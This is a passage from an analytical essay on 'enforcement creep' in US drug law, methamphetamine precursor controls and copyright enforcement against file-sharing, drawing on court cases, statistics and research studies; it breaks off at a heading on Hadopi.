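Evasion can lead lawmakers to widen an offence, as one part of the committee's bill did. Under existing law it was illegal to acquire marijuana without paying a special tax, but prosecutors had to bring the case where the buyer had acquired it, and agents often caught people elsewhere. The bill therefore made it a crime to transport or conceal untaxed marijuana as well, so that prosecutors could bring the case wherever agents found the drug. The bill also made it a crime to use a telephone or other communication facility to commit a drug offence, with a sentence of two to five years in prison.

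Congress repealed the sentence increases of the 1950s in 1970. More people had used drugs in the 1960s, and judges had to give many of them long sentences. Prosecutors, prison wardens and prisoners' families complained. Mascharka, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Development of Mandatory Minimum Sentencing Laws*, reports that Congress explained the repeal by saying longer sentences "had not shown the expected overall reduction in drug law violations". In this case, widespread evasion became an argument for lighter penalties, including among prosecutors and wardens.

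The retreat did not last, as New York adopted severe minimum sentences in 1973 and Congress followed in the 1980s. Pew Charitable Trusts (2015) point to public concern about drug-related crime, as the national violent crime rate rose by 41% between 1983 and 1991. Alarm about crack, a smokable form of cocaine, was particularly strong. *Findings, Discussion, and Recommendations*, a chapter of an official report on cocaine sentencing, says that Congress "expedited the usual legislative process" to pass the 1986 act. These penalties were a response more to a perceived new and growing harm than to evasion of the 1970 law, so most of them are only weak examples of enforcement creep.

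The same act contains a better example of enforcement creep. Chemists had been slightly altering the molecules of banned drugs to make substances that were not on the list, so Congress allowed prosecutors to treat a "substantially similar" chemical as a banned drug if the seller meant it for human consumption.

Under the weights set in 1986, 5 grams of crack brought the same five-year minimum sentence as 500 grams of powder cocaine. *Correcting Course* (2013), a report by FAMM, which campaigns against mandatory minimums, argues that these sentences worked no better than those of the 1950s. In 2010 Congress raised the crack threshold to 28 grams for the five-year minimum and 280 grams for the ten-year minimum, which reduced the ratio between powder and crack from 100 to 1 to about 18 to 1 (FAMM, *Federal Mandatory Minimum Drug Sentences*, 2018). In 2018 Congress cut the minimum for some people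 with one serious earlier conviction from 20 years to 15, and for some with two from life to 25 years.

Even when the minimums were harshest, courts did not impose them on everyone who qualified. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2011) examined 19,896 people whom federal courts convicted in 2010 of offences carrying a minimum sentence, more than three-quarters of them for drug trafficking. Almost half were exempted because they had helped investigators or qualified for a "safety valve" for low-level offenders. Their sentences averaged 63 months, compared with 139 for the others. The Commission also found from its interviews and data that courts and prosecutors tend to apply excessively severe minimums inconsistently. Prohibition courts had similarly used bargain days to get round a harsh law, but Congress had authorized the exemptions from the minimums.

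### Policing, forfeiture and prison

Drug enforcement changed policing as well as sentencing. The 1956 bill let federal narcotics agents carry guns, make some arrests without a warrant, and search at any hour if a judge found probable cause. Previously, agents applying for a night search had to show with certainty that the drugs were on the premises.

Congress brought wiretaps under a warrant system in 1968, and the number of orders then grew from 564 in 1980 to 4,148 in 2015. The U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* gives the figures since: the total fell to 1,735 in 2025, and the number with drugs as the most serious suspected offence fell from 3,292 to 887. The largest recent drop came at the Drug Enforcement Administration, which said it had been clearing a backlog in 2024. Even so, drugs remain the main reason for a wiretap:

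| Year | Drugs the most serious offence | Including applications that combined drugs with other offences |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 79% | – |
| 2019 | 39% | 76% |
| 2024 | 49% | 80% |
| 2025 | 51% | 83% |

The 2019 figures come from Drug Policy Facts' *Total Number of Wiretaps for Drug Offenses in the US*, which quotes that year's official report. The 2024 figures come from the U.S. Courts. The two columns show different trends because the first depends on how prosecutors classify a case with several suspected crimes. The number of drug wiretaps has clearly fallen since 2015, but their importance among all wiretaps probably has not fallen much.

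Wiretaps of this kind target named investigations and fall far short of monitoring the whole public, but they still capture many conversations. In one drug case in Hampden, Massachusetts, investigators intercepted 315,815 messages in 98 days.

The 1970 act that removed most minimum sentences also let federal drug agents enter a home without knocking if the occupants might otherwise destroy evidence. Congress withdrew that power in 1974 after agents had raided the wrong homes, but local police continued no-knock raids under state law. No national count exists, but by extrapolating from surveys, the criminologist Peter Kraska estimated that police paramilitary units were deployed about 3,000 times a year around 1980 and about 45,000 times a year in the mid-2000s, mostly for drug raids in which officers gave little or no warning. Several states have since banned or restricted no-knock warrants,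 particularly after police in Louisville killed Breonna Taylor during a drug raid in 2020.

In 1970, Congress let federal agents seize drugs and the vehicles that carried them. It added the proceeds of drug sales in 1978, and land and houses in 1984. The 1984 law also let federal agencies keep forfeiture proceeds and share them with local police, which created the financial incentive that Baicker and Jacobson studied. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against forfeiture, reports in *Policing for Profit* that the Justice Department's forfeiture fund took in $94 million in 1986 and $4.5 billion in 2014. The later figure includes large fraud cases, so drug forfeiture grew less than these totals suggest. In 2000, Congress restricted forfeiture slightly by shifting the burden of proof from owners to the government in most civil cases.

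The number of people in prisons and jails for drug offences also rose, from about 41,000 in 1980 to about 453,000 in 2017, according to the Sentencing Project, which campaigns for shorter sentences.

On the five dimensions, alcohol and drug law tightened and loosened as follows:

| Dimension | Alcohol, 1920–1933 | Drugs: where the law tightened | Drugs: where it loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be punished | Makers and sellers throughout, but not drinkers | People who manage premises used for drugs (1986); minor members of a conspiracy (1988) | State cannabis laws protect many users and sellers from state prosecution |
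| What is covered | Medical beer added in 1921; weak beer freed in 1933 | Marijuana (1937); chemical lookalikes (1986) | Congress freed hemp, a low-strength form of cannabis, in 2018 |
| How severe the penalties are | Tenfold rise in maximums for a first sale (1929) | 1951, 1956, 1986 and 1988 | 1970, 2010 and 2018 |
| Which third parties must police | Doctors and pharmacists from the start, more tightly from 1921 | Banks, through laws against money laundering (1986) | Little change |
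| How far ordinary people are monitored | Car searches and wiretaps without warrants | Night searches (1956); no-knock raids (1970) | Warrants for wiretaps (1967); repeal of the federal no-knock power (1974) |

Penalties are the measures most often reversed. Duties on third parties have been much more durable, perhaps because a bank passes the cost to its customers in small amounts, while the whole burden of a long sentence falls on the prisoner's family.

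### What tougher enforcement did to prices

Heroin and cocaine became cheaper in the United States between 1990 and 2007, although their prices should have risen if enforcement had made them much scarcer. *The Temporal Relationship Between Drug Supply Indicators* (Werb et al., 2013) reports that, after adjustment for inflation and purity, the price of heroin fell by 81% and that of cocaine by 80%. Average purity rose by 60% for heroin and 11% for cocaine. The data come from drugs that agents bought or seized, which are not a random sample of the market, but sampling errors are unlikely to account for such a large decline in price.

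Drug prices might have fallen further without enforcement, so a falling price does not prove that enforcement had no effect. In *An Empirical Analysis of Imprisoning Drug Offenders*, Ilyana Kuziemko and Steven Levitt (2004) tried to measure that effect by comparing differences in how harshly states punished drug offenders with local cocaine prices. The number of drug prisoners had grown about fifteenfold between 1980 and 2000. Kuziemko and Levitt estimated that the tougher punishment since 1985 had left cocaine prices 5 to 15% higher than they would otherwise have been.

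With the elasticity of about −0.5 that Becker, Murphy and Grossman used, a price increase of 5 to 15% would reduce consumption by roughly 2.5 to 7.5%. Kuziemko and Levitt found that imprisoning drug offenders reduced violent and property crime almost as much as imprisoning other offenders did, but they thought the increase in drug imprisonment was unlikely to have been worth its cost.

*Does Tougher Enforcement Make Drugs More Expensive?* (Pollack and Reuter, 2014) reviewed the wider research and found little evidence that a higher risk of arrest, imprisonment or seizure raises prices even at the stage of the trade that police target, let alone on the street. The studies were few and used very different measures, and in all of them it was hard to tell cause from effect. For example, police may arrest more dealers where a market is growing, which would make enforcement look useless even if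 it was slowing that growth.

Several things could explain such a weak effect. When a dealer goes to prison, someone else can serve his customers. Smugglers gain experience and find cheaper routes. A long sentence may also do little to deter a young seller who doubts that the police will catch him, which would fit Nagin's evidence on certainty and severity.

Enforcement can also change which drugs are sold. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about fifty times as strong as heroin, is made without growing poppies, and a small package can supply many doses. Enforcement favours such drugs because they are easier to hide, although low production costs would have made fentanyl attractive anyway. It has replaced much of the heroin in the American market and killed far more people than heroin has.

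### The case for prohibition

Supporters of prohibition can accept nearly all this evidence. Pollack and Reuter themselves distinguish between having a ban and making it harsher. They think a ban raises prices well above those in a legal market, even if the tenth year of a prison sentence adds almost nothing to them. Illegal suppliers can't advertise, borrow from banks, enforce contracts in court or build large, efficient factories. They also have to pay people to take risks. They face these handicaps even when enforcement is light.

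It is uncertain how much prohibition raises drug prices. *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices* (Miron, 2003) compared how much prices rise from farm to consumer for illegal drugs and for legal goods such as coffee. It estimated that cocaine cost two to four times what it would in a legal market, and heroin six to nineteen times. Earlier researchers had suggested far larger multiples. Even a doubling is several times the price increase that Kuziemko and Levitt attribute to years of tougher sentences.

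Legal cannabis provides a rough test. Retail prices fell considerably in the first states to allow sales, which supports the argument. Use has also grown. The drug-policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins found that about 17.7 million Americans reported using cannabis daily or almost daily in 2022, more than the number who drank that often. Legalisation can't explain all of the increase, because heavy use had been rising since the early 1990s, before any state had legalised recreational sales.

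Prohibition probably reduces drug use, as it reduced alcohol use. Whether it is worthwhile also depends on harms that prices don't measure, such as violence between suppliers, poisonous products and the imprisonment of people who would otherwise be working or raising children. For understanding enforcement creep, it is more useful to distinguish a ban from a harsher ban, because most of the benefit appears to come from the original restriction, and most of the expansion since then has added comparatively little.

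### From longer sentences to military force

Since 2025 the federal government has escalated in ways that go beyond criminal law. The most conventional step was the HALT Fentanyl Act, which the president signed in July 2025. It permanently banned fentanyl-related substances as a class, so that a chemist cannot escape the strictest controls by changing one part of the molecule. A mixture weighing 100 grams or more carries a minimum prison sentence of ten years. The act continues the approach of 1986, and it meets the test for enforcement creep because it was meant to stop people from inventing new drugs that were not on the list of banned ones.

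In February 2025 the State Department designated six Mexican trafficking groups and two other Latin American gangs as foreign terrorist organisations. Anyone who knowingly gives such a group money, services or other material support can go to prison for up to 20 years, even if they never handle drugs. Banks that discover a designated group's money must hold it and report it to the Treasury. The designations thus allowed prosecutors to charge more people and gave banks more duties, without a new vote in Congress.

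The armed forces began attacking suspected drug boats that September. The first strike, in the Caribbean, killed 11 people, and by the end of the year the strikes had killed more than 100. In December the president signed an order calling illicit fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction. In it, he directed prosecutors to seek tougher sentences and the defence secretary to consider lending them military resources. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and took him to New York to face drug-trafficking and weapons charges. Strikes on boats continued that year.

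Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the first strike by saying that traffickers expected to lose a small share of their cargo and treated it as a business cost, so intercepting boats did not stop them but blowing them up would. The Jones Act rested on the same reasoning, which Rubio used to justify killing people without a trial.

The administration also justified the strikes by the harm drugs cause, describing traffickers as enemies in an armed conflict whose drugs kill Americans. Many legal scholars reject that description and regard the strikes as unlawful killings. Overdose deaths had already fallen by about 27% in 2024, which weakens the argument that growing harm required new measures, though there were still around 80,000 deaths that year. The strikes are also poorly suited to stopping fentanyl, because most of it comes overland from Mexico, while boats in the Caribbean and eastern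 Pacific mainly carry cocaine.

### Cannabis and Oregon

During the same period, many states legalised cannabis. California allowed medical use in 1996, Colorado and Washington voted to allow recreational use in 2012, and by the end of 2025 recreational use was legal in 24 states. Federal law still banned cannabis, but since 2014 Congress had forbidden the Justice Department to spend money on obstructing state medical programmes. In December 2025 the president ordered the attorney general to speed up moving cannabis from Schedule I, the strictest category of controlled drugs, to Schedule III. Rescheduling would reduce taxes for cannabis businesses and make research easier, but it would not legalise recreational sales under federal law.

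Public opinion on cannabis fits poorly with Volokh's marijuana example, because it softened after decades of enforcement. Gallup found that 12% of Americans favoured legalisation in 1969 and 70% in 2023. Tens of millions of people had used the drug, so the typical offender was a friend or relative. States could also change their own laws one at a time, which gave voters elsewhere evidence of the effects. Moving away from a national ban gradually made repeal easier than a single vote would have.

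Partial legalisation can also produce enforcement creep if people use the permitted product to get around the remaining ban. When Congress legalised hemp in 2018, it defined hemp by its content of one intoxicating chemical, and companies used this definition to sell intoxicating drinks and sweets in states where marijuana was illegal. In November 2025 Congress voted to ban most of these products, starting a year later.

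Oregon relaxed drug prohibition more than any other state and later reversed the change. In November 2020, 58% of its voters approved Measure 110, which removed criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of any drug. From February 2021, police could issue a $100 ticket, which the recipient could cancel by calling a hotline for a health screening. Most people ignored the tickets, and very few called. New treatment services were slow to open, while fentanyl was spreading and drug use was visible on the streets of Portland.

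In 2024 Oregon's legislature made drug possession a crime again from that September, with up to 180 days in jail. Legislators who supported the change could point to people ignoring the tickets and to a real increase in overdose deaths. Studies disagree about whether decriminalisation contributed to the deaths. Michael Zoorob and colleagues (2024) found no association after accounting for the arrival of fentanyl, which had reached Oregon later than the eastern states. Unlike the old law, the new one encouraged counties to offer treatment before prosecution, and their programmes differ widely.

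## Controls on the ingredients of methamphetamine

A government that can't find every illegal laboratory may try to control what the laboratories need. Methamphetamine is a powerful, addictive stimulant, and its precursors, the legal ingredients used to make it, include the medicines ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. Millions of Americans buy pseudoephedrine in cold remedies such as Sudafed. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) points out that manufacturing these chemicals requires a complex, large-scale industrial process, so the supply has a chokepoint. In 1988 Congress started near that chokepoint by regulating bulk powder. By the end of 2006, shops were recording the name of almost everyone who bought a packet of pseudoephedrine tablets.

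### Closing one exemption after another

The first law grew out of cocaine policy. The official at the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) who led the drafting told PBS that he then saw a chance to deal with methamphetamine laboratories too. Makers of cold remedies lobbied to keep finished medicines out of the act, and Congress exempted them. Each later law closed part of the gap that the previous one had left:

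| Law | What it newly controlled | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act, 1988 | Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in bulk powder | Tablets |
| Domestic Chemical Diversion Control Act, 1993 | Tablets containing ephedrine alone | Pseudoephedrine tablets |
| Comprehensive Methamphetamine Control Act, 1996 | Sales of pseudoephedrine above 24 grams | Blister packs |
| Methamphetamine Anti-Proliferation Act, 2000 | Sales above 9 grams | Blister packs |
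| Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act, 2005 | Nearly all retail sales, including blister packs | Groups of buyers who each stay within the limit |

Producers adapted quickly. Record-keeping for ephedrine tablets began in April 1994, and DEA's notice *Combination Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Being Seized* reported a "dramatic change" in ingredients shortly afterwards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Drug Makers Buying Up Sinus Pills From Stores*, one family with three shops in southern California sold about 82,000 pounds of pseudoephedrine products in less than a year. DEA later acknowledged that the 1993 act had "led to the increased diversion of pseudoephedrine tablets" and gave this as the reason for the 1996 act, which is unusually direct evidence of enforcement creep.

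These laws burdened distributors and mail-order firms, but ordinary customers barely noticed them because shops sold most cold tablets in blister packs. Laboratory seizures still rose every year after 1995, reaching 5,786 in 1998, according to a U.S. Senate (1999) hearing.

### The shutdown of two suppliers in 1995

In May 1995 DEA shut down two companies that had supplied more than half of the precursors used to make methamphetamine nationally. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, treated the shutdown as a natural experiment. Supply fell abruptly, so a sharp change in prices or hospital admissions just afterwards was probably a result. They compared records from before and after the shutdown, mostly from California:

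| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Down 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Down 35% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Down 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
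| Methamphetamine use among people under arrest | Down 55% | No separate figure |
| Property and violent crime | No evidence of a substantial fall | – |

In their later paper, Dobkin and colleagues rank this shortage and a heroin shortage in Australia as probably the two largest and most abrupt in any developed country in forty years. The methamphetamine shortage kept many people out of hospital. But other suppliers replaced the two companies within months, and crime did not noticeably fall even while far fewer people were using the drug.

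The study's main weakness is that it relies largely on changes over time, so its estimates may include the effects of other events around 1995. *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, in Correctional News, reports that American and foreign officials had blocked or seized about 200 tons of ephedrine on its way to traffickers in the preceding 18 months. Regulations were changing too. *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (2003), an editorial in *Addiction*, discusses research by Cunningham and Liu, who linked new rules in 1989, 1995 and 1997 to sharp falls in hospital admissions in three western states. The two studies attribute the improvement in 1995 to different measures, but both suggest that cutting off precursors can reduce harm temporarily.

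### Limits, identity checks and logbooks

By 2004 police were reporting more than 24,000 laboratory incidents a year, according to *Drug Control* (2013), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. That figure includes dumped waste and seized equipment as well as working laboratories. In 2004 Oklahoma became the first state to require customers to show photo identification and pharmacists to keep pseudoephedrine behind the counter and log every sale. Another 34 states passed restrictions by 2006, and the federal act of 2005, signed in March 2006, set a national minimum.

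The act limits each customer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days. An adult taking the maximum labelled dose of 240 milligrams every day would use no more than 7.2 grams in 30 days, so one customer can buy enough for one such adult but not for two. DEA's *Preventing the Retail Diversion of Pseudoephedrine* (2008) lists what goes in the logbook: the customer's name, address and signature, the product and quantity, and the date and time. The shop must keep the record for at least two years. The act exempts a sale from the logbook only if it is a single package containing no more than 60 milligrams, about two ordinary tablets.

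These duties made shops police their customers, and the government can pursue shops that fail to do so. DEA's *Nutritional Supplement Chain Reaches Settlement In Connection With Drug Diversion* (2015) describes a civil case that a chain of nutrition shops in New England settled that year. The government alleged that the chain had sold too much ephedrine online and failed to submit monthly sales reports.

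Dobkin and colleagues measured the effect of the state laws by comparing changes in states that acted early with those in states that acted later, because laboratory discoveries had begun falling nationally before most of the laws took effect. They estimated that the restrictions reduced the number of laboratories in a state by 36% and production capacity by about 26%. They may have slightly underestimated the reduction, because some police departments used the logbooks to find laboratories they would otherwise have missed.

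The study found no evidence that people used less methamphetamine after the laws. The average price had been $49 a gram, and estimates of the change ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89, none of them statistically significant. Purity, if anything, rose slightly. Positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients did not change significantly, and neither did drug arrests. Users apparently switched to methamphetamine from other sources, which was easy because smaller domestic laboratories had supplied only 35% of the drug in 2004, by the DEA's estimate.

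### Electronic tracking and group buying

Laboratory incidents fell to about 7,000 in 2007 but climbed above 15,000 in 2010. GAO attributed the rise partly to smaller-scale production and partly to "smurfing", in which people each buy the legal maximum at several shops and pool their purchases. A box that cost $7 or less could resell for $30 to $100. Paper logbooks did little to prevent this because a pharmacist could not see what a customer had bought at other shops.

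States therefore began linking the logbooks electronically. Most chose the National Precursor Log Exchange, which checks each customer's purchases across all participating states and alerts the shop to refuse a sale above the limit. Police can put a person on a watch list and receive an email when that person buys the medicine. Pseudoephedrine manufacturers pay for the system, which helps them keep their products available without a prescription. In 2011 it covered 11 states, logged about 15.5 million purchases and blocked about 435,000. By 2017 more than 30 states were using it, according to the Oregon Legislature's *HB 2648 Staff Measure Summary*.

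Laboratory incidents kept rising in the three states that had used electronic tracking the longest:

| State | Tracking began | Incidents in 2004 | Incidents in 2007 | Incidents in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 2008 | 622 | 310 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 914 | 114 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 2,326 |

Incidents might have risen even faster without tracking, but a limit on each person does little to limit how much a group can buy. In 2012 police in Tennessee found at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identities to buy 664 grams over nine months. The tracking system blocked only one of their purchases. Eight people using their real names could have bought almost as much, 648 grams, without breaking the federal limit.

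Tracking even made some investigations harder. Officers in Indiana and Tennessee had used purchases above the limit as grounds for a search warrant, and they lost that evidence once the system blocked those purchases.

### Prescription rules and their repeal

Oregon began requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine in July 2006, and Mississippi followed in July 2010. By 2012, 63 cities and counties in Missouri had similar rules. Under identity checks, anyone with an identity card could buy the medicine whether or not they had a cold, and the prescription rules were meant to close that gap.

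Prescription rules probably reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories, though by how much is uncertain. Oregon's laboratory incidents had already fallen by nearly 63% from their 2004 peak before its rule began. GAO adjusted for other factors and found that the rule was associated with a further fall of more than 90%, but two 2012 studies, by Cunningham and colleagues and by Strauberg and Sharma, did not find such an effect. Neighbouring states without the rule also had 76 to 94% fewer incidents in 2011 than in 2005. In Mississippi, which also required prescriptions, incidents fell by 66% from their peak, but DEA had no money left for laboratory clean-ups for much of 2011, which gave police everywhere less reason to report what they found.

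People evaded Mississippi's prescription rule for pseudoephedrine by buying it in other states, which led to restrictions on customers in states that had not adopted the rule. Buyers with Mississippi identification made more than 172,000 purchases in neighbouring states after those states joined the tracking system, and some of the medicine went to laboratories. In 2011 Arkansas barred pharmacists from selling pseudoephedrine without a prescription to anyone who lacked an Arkansas or active-duty military identity card. The state also required pharmacists to judge whether each customer had a medical need, and Walmart then stopped selling the medicine there without a prescription. In 2012 Alabama began requiring prescriptions from residents of prescription-only states.

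Oregon's legislators eventually repealed the prescription requirement for pseudoephedrine. The Hermiston Herald's *Bill erasing requirement for pseudoephedrine prescription passes House* noted that methamphetamine production had moved from local laboratories to Mexico, and that Mississippi had recently passed a similar bill. Oregon's Senate approved the repeal by 27 votes to 2, the Portland Tribune reported in June 2021. Since January 2022, adults in Oregon have been able to buy the medicine without seeing a doctor, but they must still show identification and stay within the federal limits, and the pharmacy must still enter the purchase in an electronic tracking system. Violations carry a maximum penalty of 364 days in jail and a $6,250 fine.

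### Displacement to Mexico

The controls displaced production as well as reducing it. DEA's *Methamphetamine Seizures Continue to Climb in the Midwest* (2019) says that the 2005 act forced American producers out of business and Mexican cartels replaced them. Seizures at the southwestern border rose by 255% between 2012 and 2017. But the act probably sped up a change that had already begun, since seizures in 2004 suggested that about half of the American supply was coming across that border. Mexico then restricted pseudoephedrine too, and large producers there switched to chemicals that are not in cold medicines, so American logbooks could do little to affect them.

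There was one sign of a shortage. According to DEA's *Methamphetamine Price/Purity Analysis of STRIDE Data*, the price of a pure gram of methamphetamine rose by 37% in the first half of 2007, from about $142 to $194. Cocaine prices rose by 24% over the same period, so disruption to trafficking, rather than pharmacy rules, probably caused at least part of the increase.

The shortage did not last. According to DEA figures in *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*, the price of a pure gram fell from $152 in 2007 to $66 in 2015, while purity rose from 56% to 92%. Domestic production fell by 56% between 2010 and 2015, but cheap imports may have done more than tracking to drive small producers out of business.

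Caulkins (2025), in *Comment to the United States Sentencing Commission Public Hearing on Methamphetamine*, put the drug's average purity at 91% even among street dealers. In recent police data, the average price was about $46 for a single gram and less than $4 a gram for buyers of a pound. These prices are not adjusted for purity and come from a different source than the earlier ones, but they show no sign of scarcity. The drug has also spread to places where it used to be rare. *Changes in Stimulant Use Over Time* reports that seizures in Pennsylvania rose by 1,500% between 2008 and 2023.

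Methamphetamine deaths rose from nearly 1,000 in 2005, probably an undercount, to about 33,000 in 2021, a figure implied by Caulkins's estimates of harm and consumption. Provisional federal data show about 29,000 deaths in 2024 involving methamphetamine and similar stimulants. Many of the people who died had also taken fentanyl, so it would be wrong to blame the precursor laws for most of this increase. Friedman and Shover, quoted in Drug War Facts' *Methamphetamine and Amphetamine-Type Stimulants*, found that by 2021 stimulants were the drugs most often found with fentanyl in overdoses in every state.

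The Czech Republic, where the methamphetamine market also consisted mainly of small producers, had a similar experience. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that organised crime became more involved after the government restricted precursors, and that public health did not clearly improve.

### Safer homes and recorded customers

Methamphetamine laboratories can burn down homes and poison the people inside, so closing them has benefits apart from any effect on drug use. Police reported more than 21,000 children affected by laboratories between 2002 and 2011. Tennessee alone removed 1,625 children from such homes in five years, at a cost of about $70 million in foster care. The DEA spent more than $142 million on clean-ups over the decade, which did not include decontaminating the buildings. Owners had to pay for decontamination, at an average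 of around $50,000 per site. An official in Oregon told GAO that the state had not removed a child from a home with an active laboratory since 2007.

Critics judge the same policy by its effect on supply. In *Meth Crisis Afflicting Portland, Maine*, Jeffrey Singer of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares it to Whack-a-Mole because production moved south and became more efficient. The controls probably prevented many fires and contaminated homes, but their effect on the national supply was small or short-lived, so they were better at reducing the number of laboratories than the number of users.

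Much of the burden fell on ordinary buyers. They had to reach a pharmacy counter while it was open, show identification and let the shop record what they bought, and in two states they also needed a prescription. Pink Sheet's *GAO Backs Prescription Pseudoephedrine Approach* (2013) describes an industry-backed study that predicted a prescription rule would cut use by 83% and leave 60 million people without treatment for colds or allergies. In Mississippi, recorded sales and prescriptions fell by about three-quarters, from 749,000 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011. Some of the lost sales had presumably been going to laboratories, and officials in both prescription states reported few complaints from patients.

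Manufacturers had offered phenylephrine as an unrestricted substitute for pseudoephedrine, but its sales in Mississippi did not rise when pseudoephedrine sales fell. In 2023, advisers to the Food and Drug Administration unanimously concluded that phenylephrine tablets do not relieve congestion at the approved dose. Shops' legal duties have continued even though most of the methamphetamine now comes from Mexico. In December 2025, DEA was still teaching pharmacies how to keep the records (*Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act (CMEA) Virtual Diversion Awareness Training*, 2025).

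## Copyright enforcement against file-sharing

Copying a song takes no ingredients that a government could ration, so the record companies looked for a point of control in the software. They found one in Napster, a program released in June 1999. Its users copied music files directly from one another's computers, but the company's servers kept the index of who had which song. The record companies sued that December. In February 2001 a federal appeals court held Napster responsible for its users' copying because the company knew about the copying, could block it and profited from it. The service shut down in July.

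Napster's successors had no central index. On the network behind Kazaa and Grokster, users' own computers handled the searches, so the software would keep working even if its makers closed. Two courts cleared Grokster for that reason. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed them in 2005, holding that a company that distributes a product to promote infringement is liable for the resulting infringement. Grokster closed within months, but many people were already moving to BitTorrent, a method of sharing large files that anyone can build into a program.

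### Lawsuits against users

By then the industry was also suing the people who shared the files. It sued 261 of them on 8 September 2003, and by 2008 it had sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000, according to *RIAA v. The People*, a critical history by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Investigators searched the networks as ordinary users did and noted the IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) of people offering songs. The industry then used subpoenas to make internet providers name the customers. Most of these people settled for a few thousand dollars.

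A court could award far more. American copyright owners can choose "statutory damages", which require no proof of loss. Congress raised the limits by half in 1999, to between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Two file-sharers who refused to settle took their cases as far as a jury verdict. *Year in Review* (2008), a survey of the lawsuits, records the first award, of $222,000 for 24 songs. The sums then went up and down for years:

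| Year | Jammie Thomas-Rasset, 24 songs | Joel Tenenbaum, 30 songs |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Jury awards $222,000 | – |
| 2009 | Second jury awards $1.92 million | Jury awards $675,000 |
| 2010 | Judge cuts award to $54,000; third jury awards $1.5 million | Judge cuts award to $67,500 |
| 2011 | Judge cuts award to $54,000 | Appeals court restores $675,000 |
| 2012 | Appeals court restores $222,000 | Trial court upholds $675,000 |
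| 2013 | Supreme Court declines to hear the case | Appeals court upholds $675,000 |

Legal action posed little financial risk to an ordinary file-sharer. Surveys in 2003 suggested that roughly 30 million American adults were downloading music. If all of them were at risk, 30,000 legal actions in five years meant that each had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being targeted, or 1 in 5,000 a year. With a typical settlement of $4,000, the expected penalty was 80 cents a year, less than the price of one song on iTunes. Spread over 30 million people, the two final jury awards add about 3 cents per person in total.

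The investigators were looking for people who offered large collections for others to copy, so the risk was much higher for them and almost zero for people who only downloaded. If there were 3 million people offering large collections, their chance of facing legal action over the five years was 1 in 100.

The lawsuits frightened people at first. In telephone surveys by the Pew Internet Project, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% that winter, though some may have kept downloading and stopped admitting it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2006) avoided that problem by tracking the files that more than 2,000 people were sharing. Sharing fell after the legal threats, but plenty of music was still available.

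By 2008 the two sides disagreed about whether the campaign had worked. The industry called the lawsuits a strong deterrent. In IP-Watch's *Both sides claim victory in US music industry file sharing litigation* (2008), EFF's lawyer Fred von Lohmann replied that the lawsuits had surely deterred some people, who had perhaps switched to sharing less publicly, but that file-sharing had grown throughout the campaign. Benton Institute's *File Sharing Lawsuits at a Crossroads, After 5 Years of RIAA Litigation* put the number of songs copied at billions a year. That December the record companies announced that they would stop suing users en masse and work with internet providers instead.

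### The ban on breaking digital locks

Congress had already created a separate anti-circumvention rule, alongside the law against copying, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The rule prohibits bypassing a measure that controls access to a work, such as the encryption on a DVD, and making or supplying tools for bypassing either access controls or copy controls. The ban covers a tool if its maker designed it mainly for bypassing these controls, if it has "only limited commercially significant purpose" otherwise, or if its seller markets it for bypassing them. Anyone who breaks the rule wilfully and for profit faces up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offence.

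The ban on bypassing access controls can reach people who infringe no copyright. Someone who buys a DVD and decrypts it to watch on a computer without licensed playback software has bypassed an access control but made no pirate copy. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, helped to publish DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. The film studios sued an American magazine, *2600*, for putting the program on its website. A federal court ordered the magazine to remove the program and any links to it, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2001. The studios did not have to prove that anyone had used DeCSS to pirate a film.

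In July 2001 the FBI arrested the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov after he gave a talk in Las Vegas about software that removed restrictions from electronic books. Prosecutors later dropped the case against him, and a jury acquitted his employer.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses, such as repairing a device or unlocking a phone, from the law's ban on breaking digital locks. These exemptions generally cover only the person who breaks the lock, so selling a program that does it can be illegal even when using it is legal. Appeals courts also disagree about whether the law requires a link to copyright infringement. In 2004 one court refused to apply it to a universal remote control for garage doors because opening a garage had nothing to do with infringement, but in 2010 another held that no such link was necessary.

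The rule extended copyright law considerably, but it is a poor example of enforcement creep because Congress was anticipating evasion more than responding to it. Congress passed the rule to implement 1996 treaties, a year before Napster existed. It has since served as a model for rules elsewhere, including a proposal to make disabling a 3D printer's block an offence, which California's legislators considered and dropped.

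### Hadopi and the three warnings

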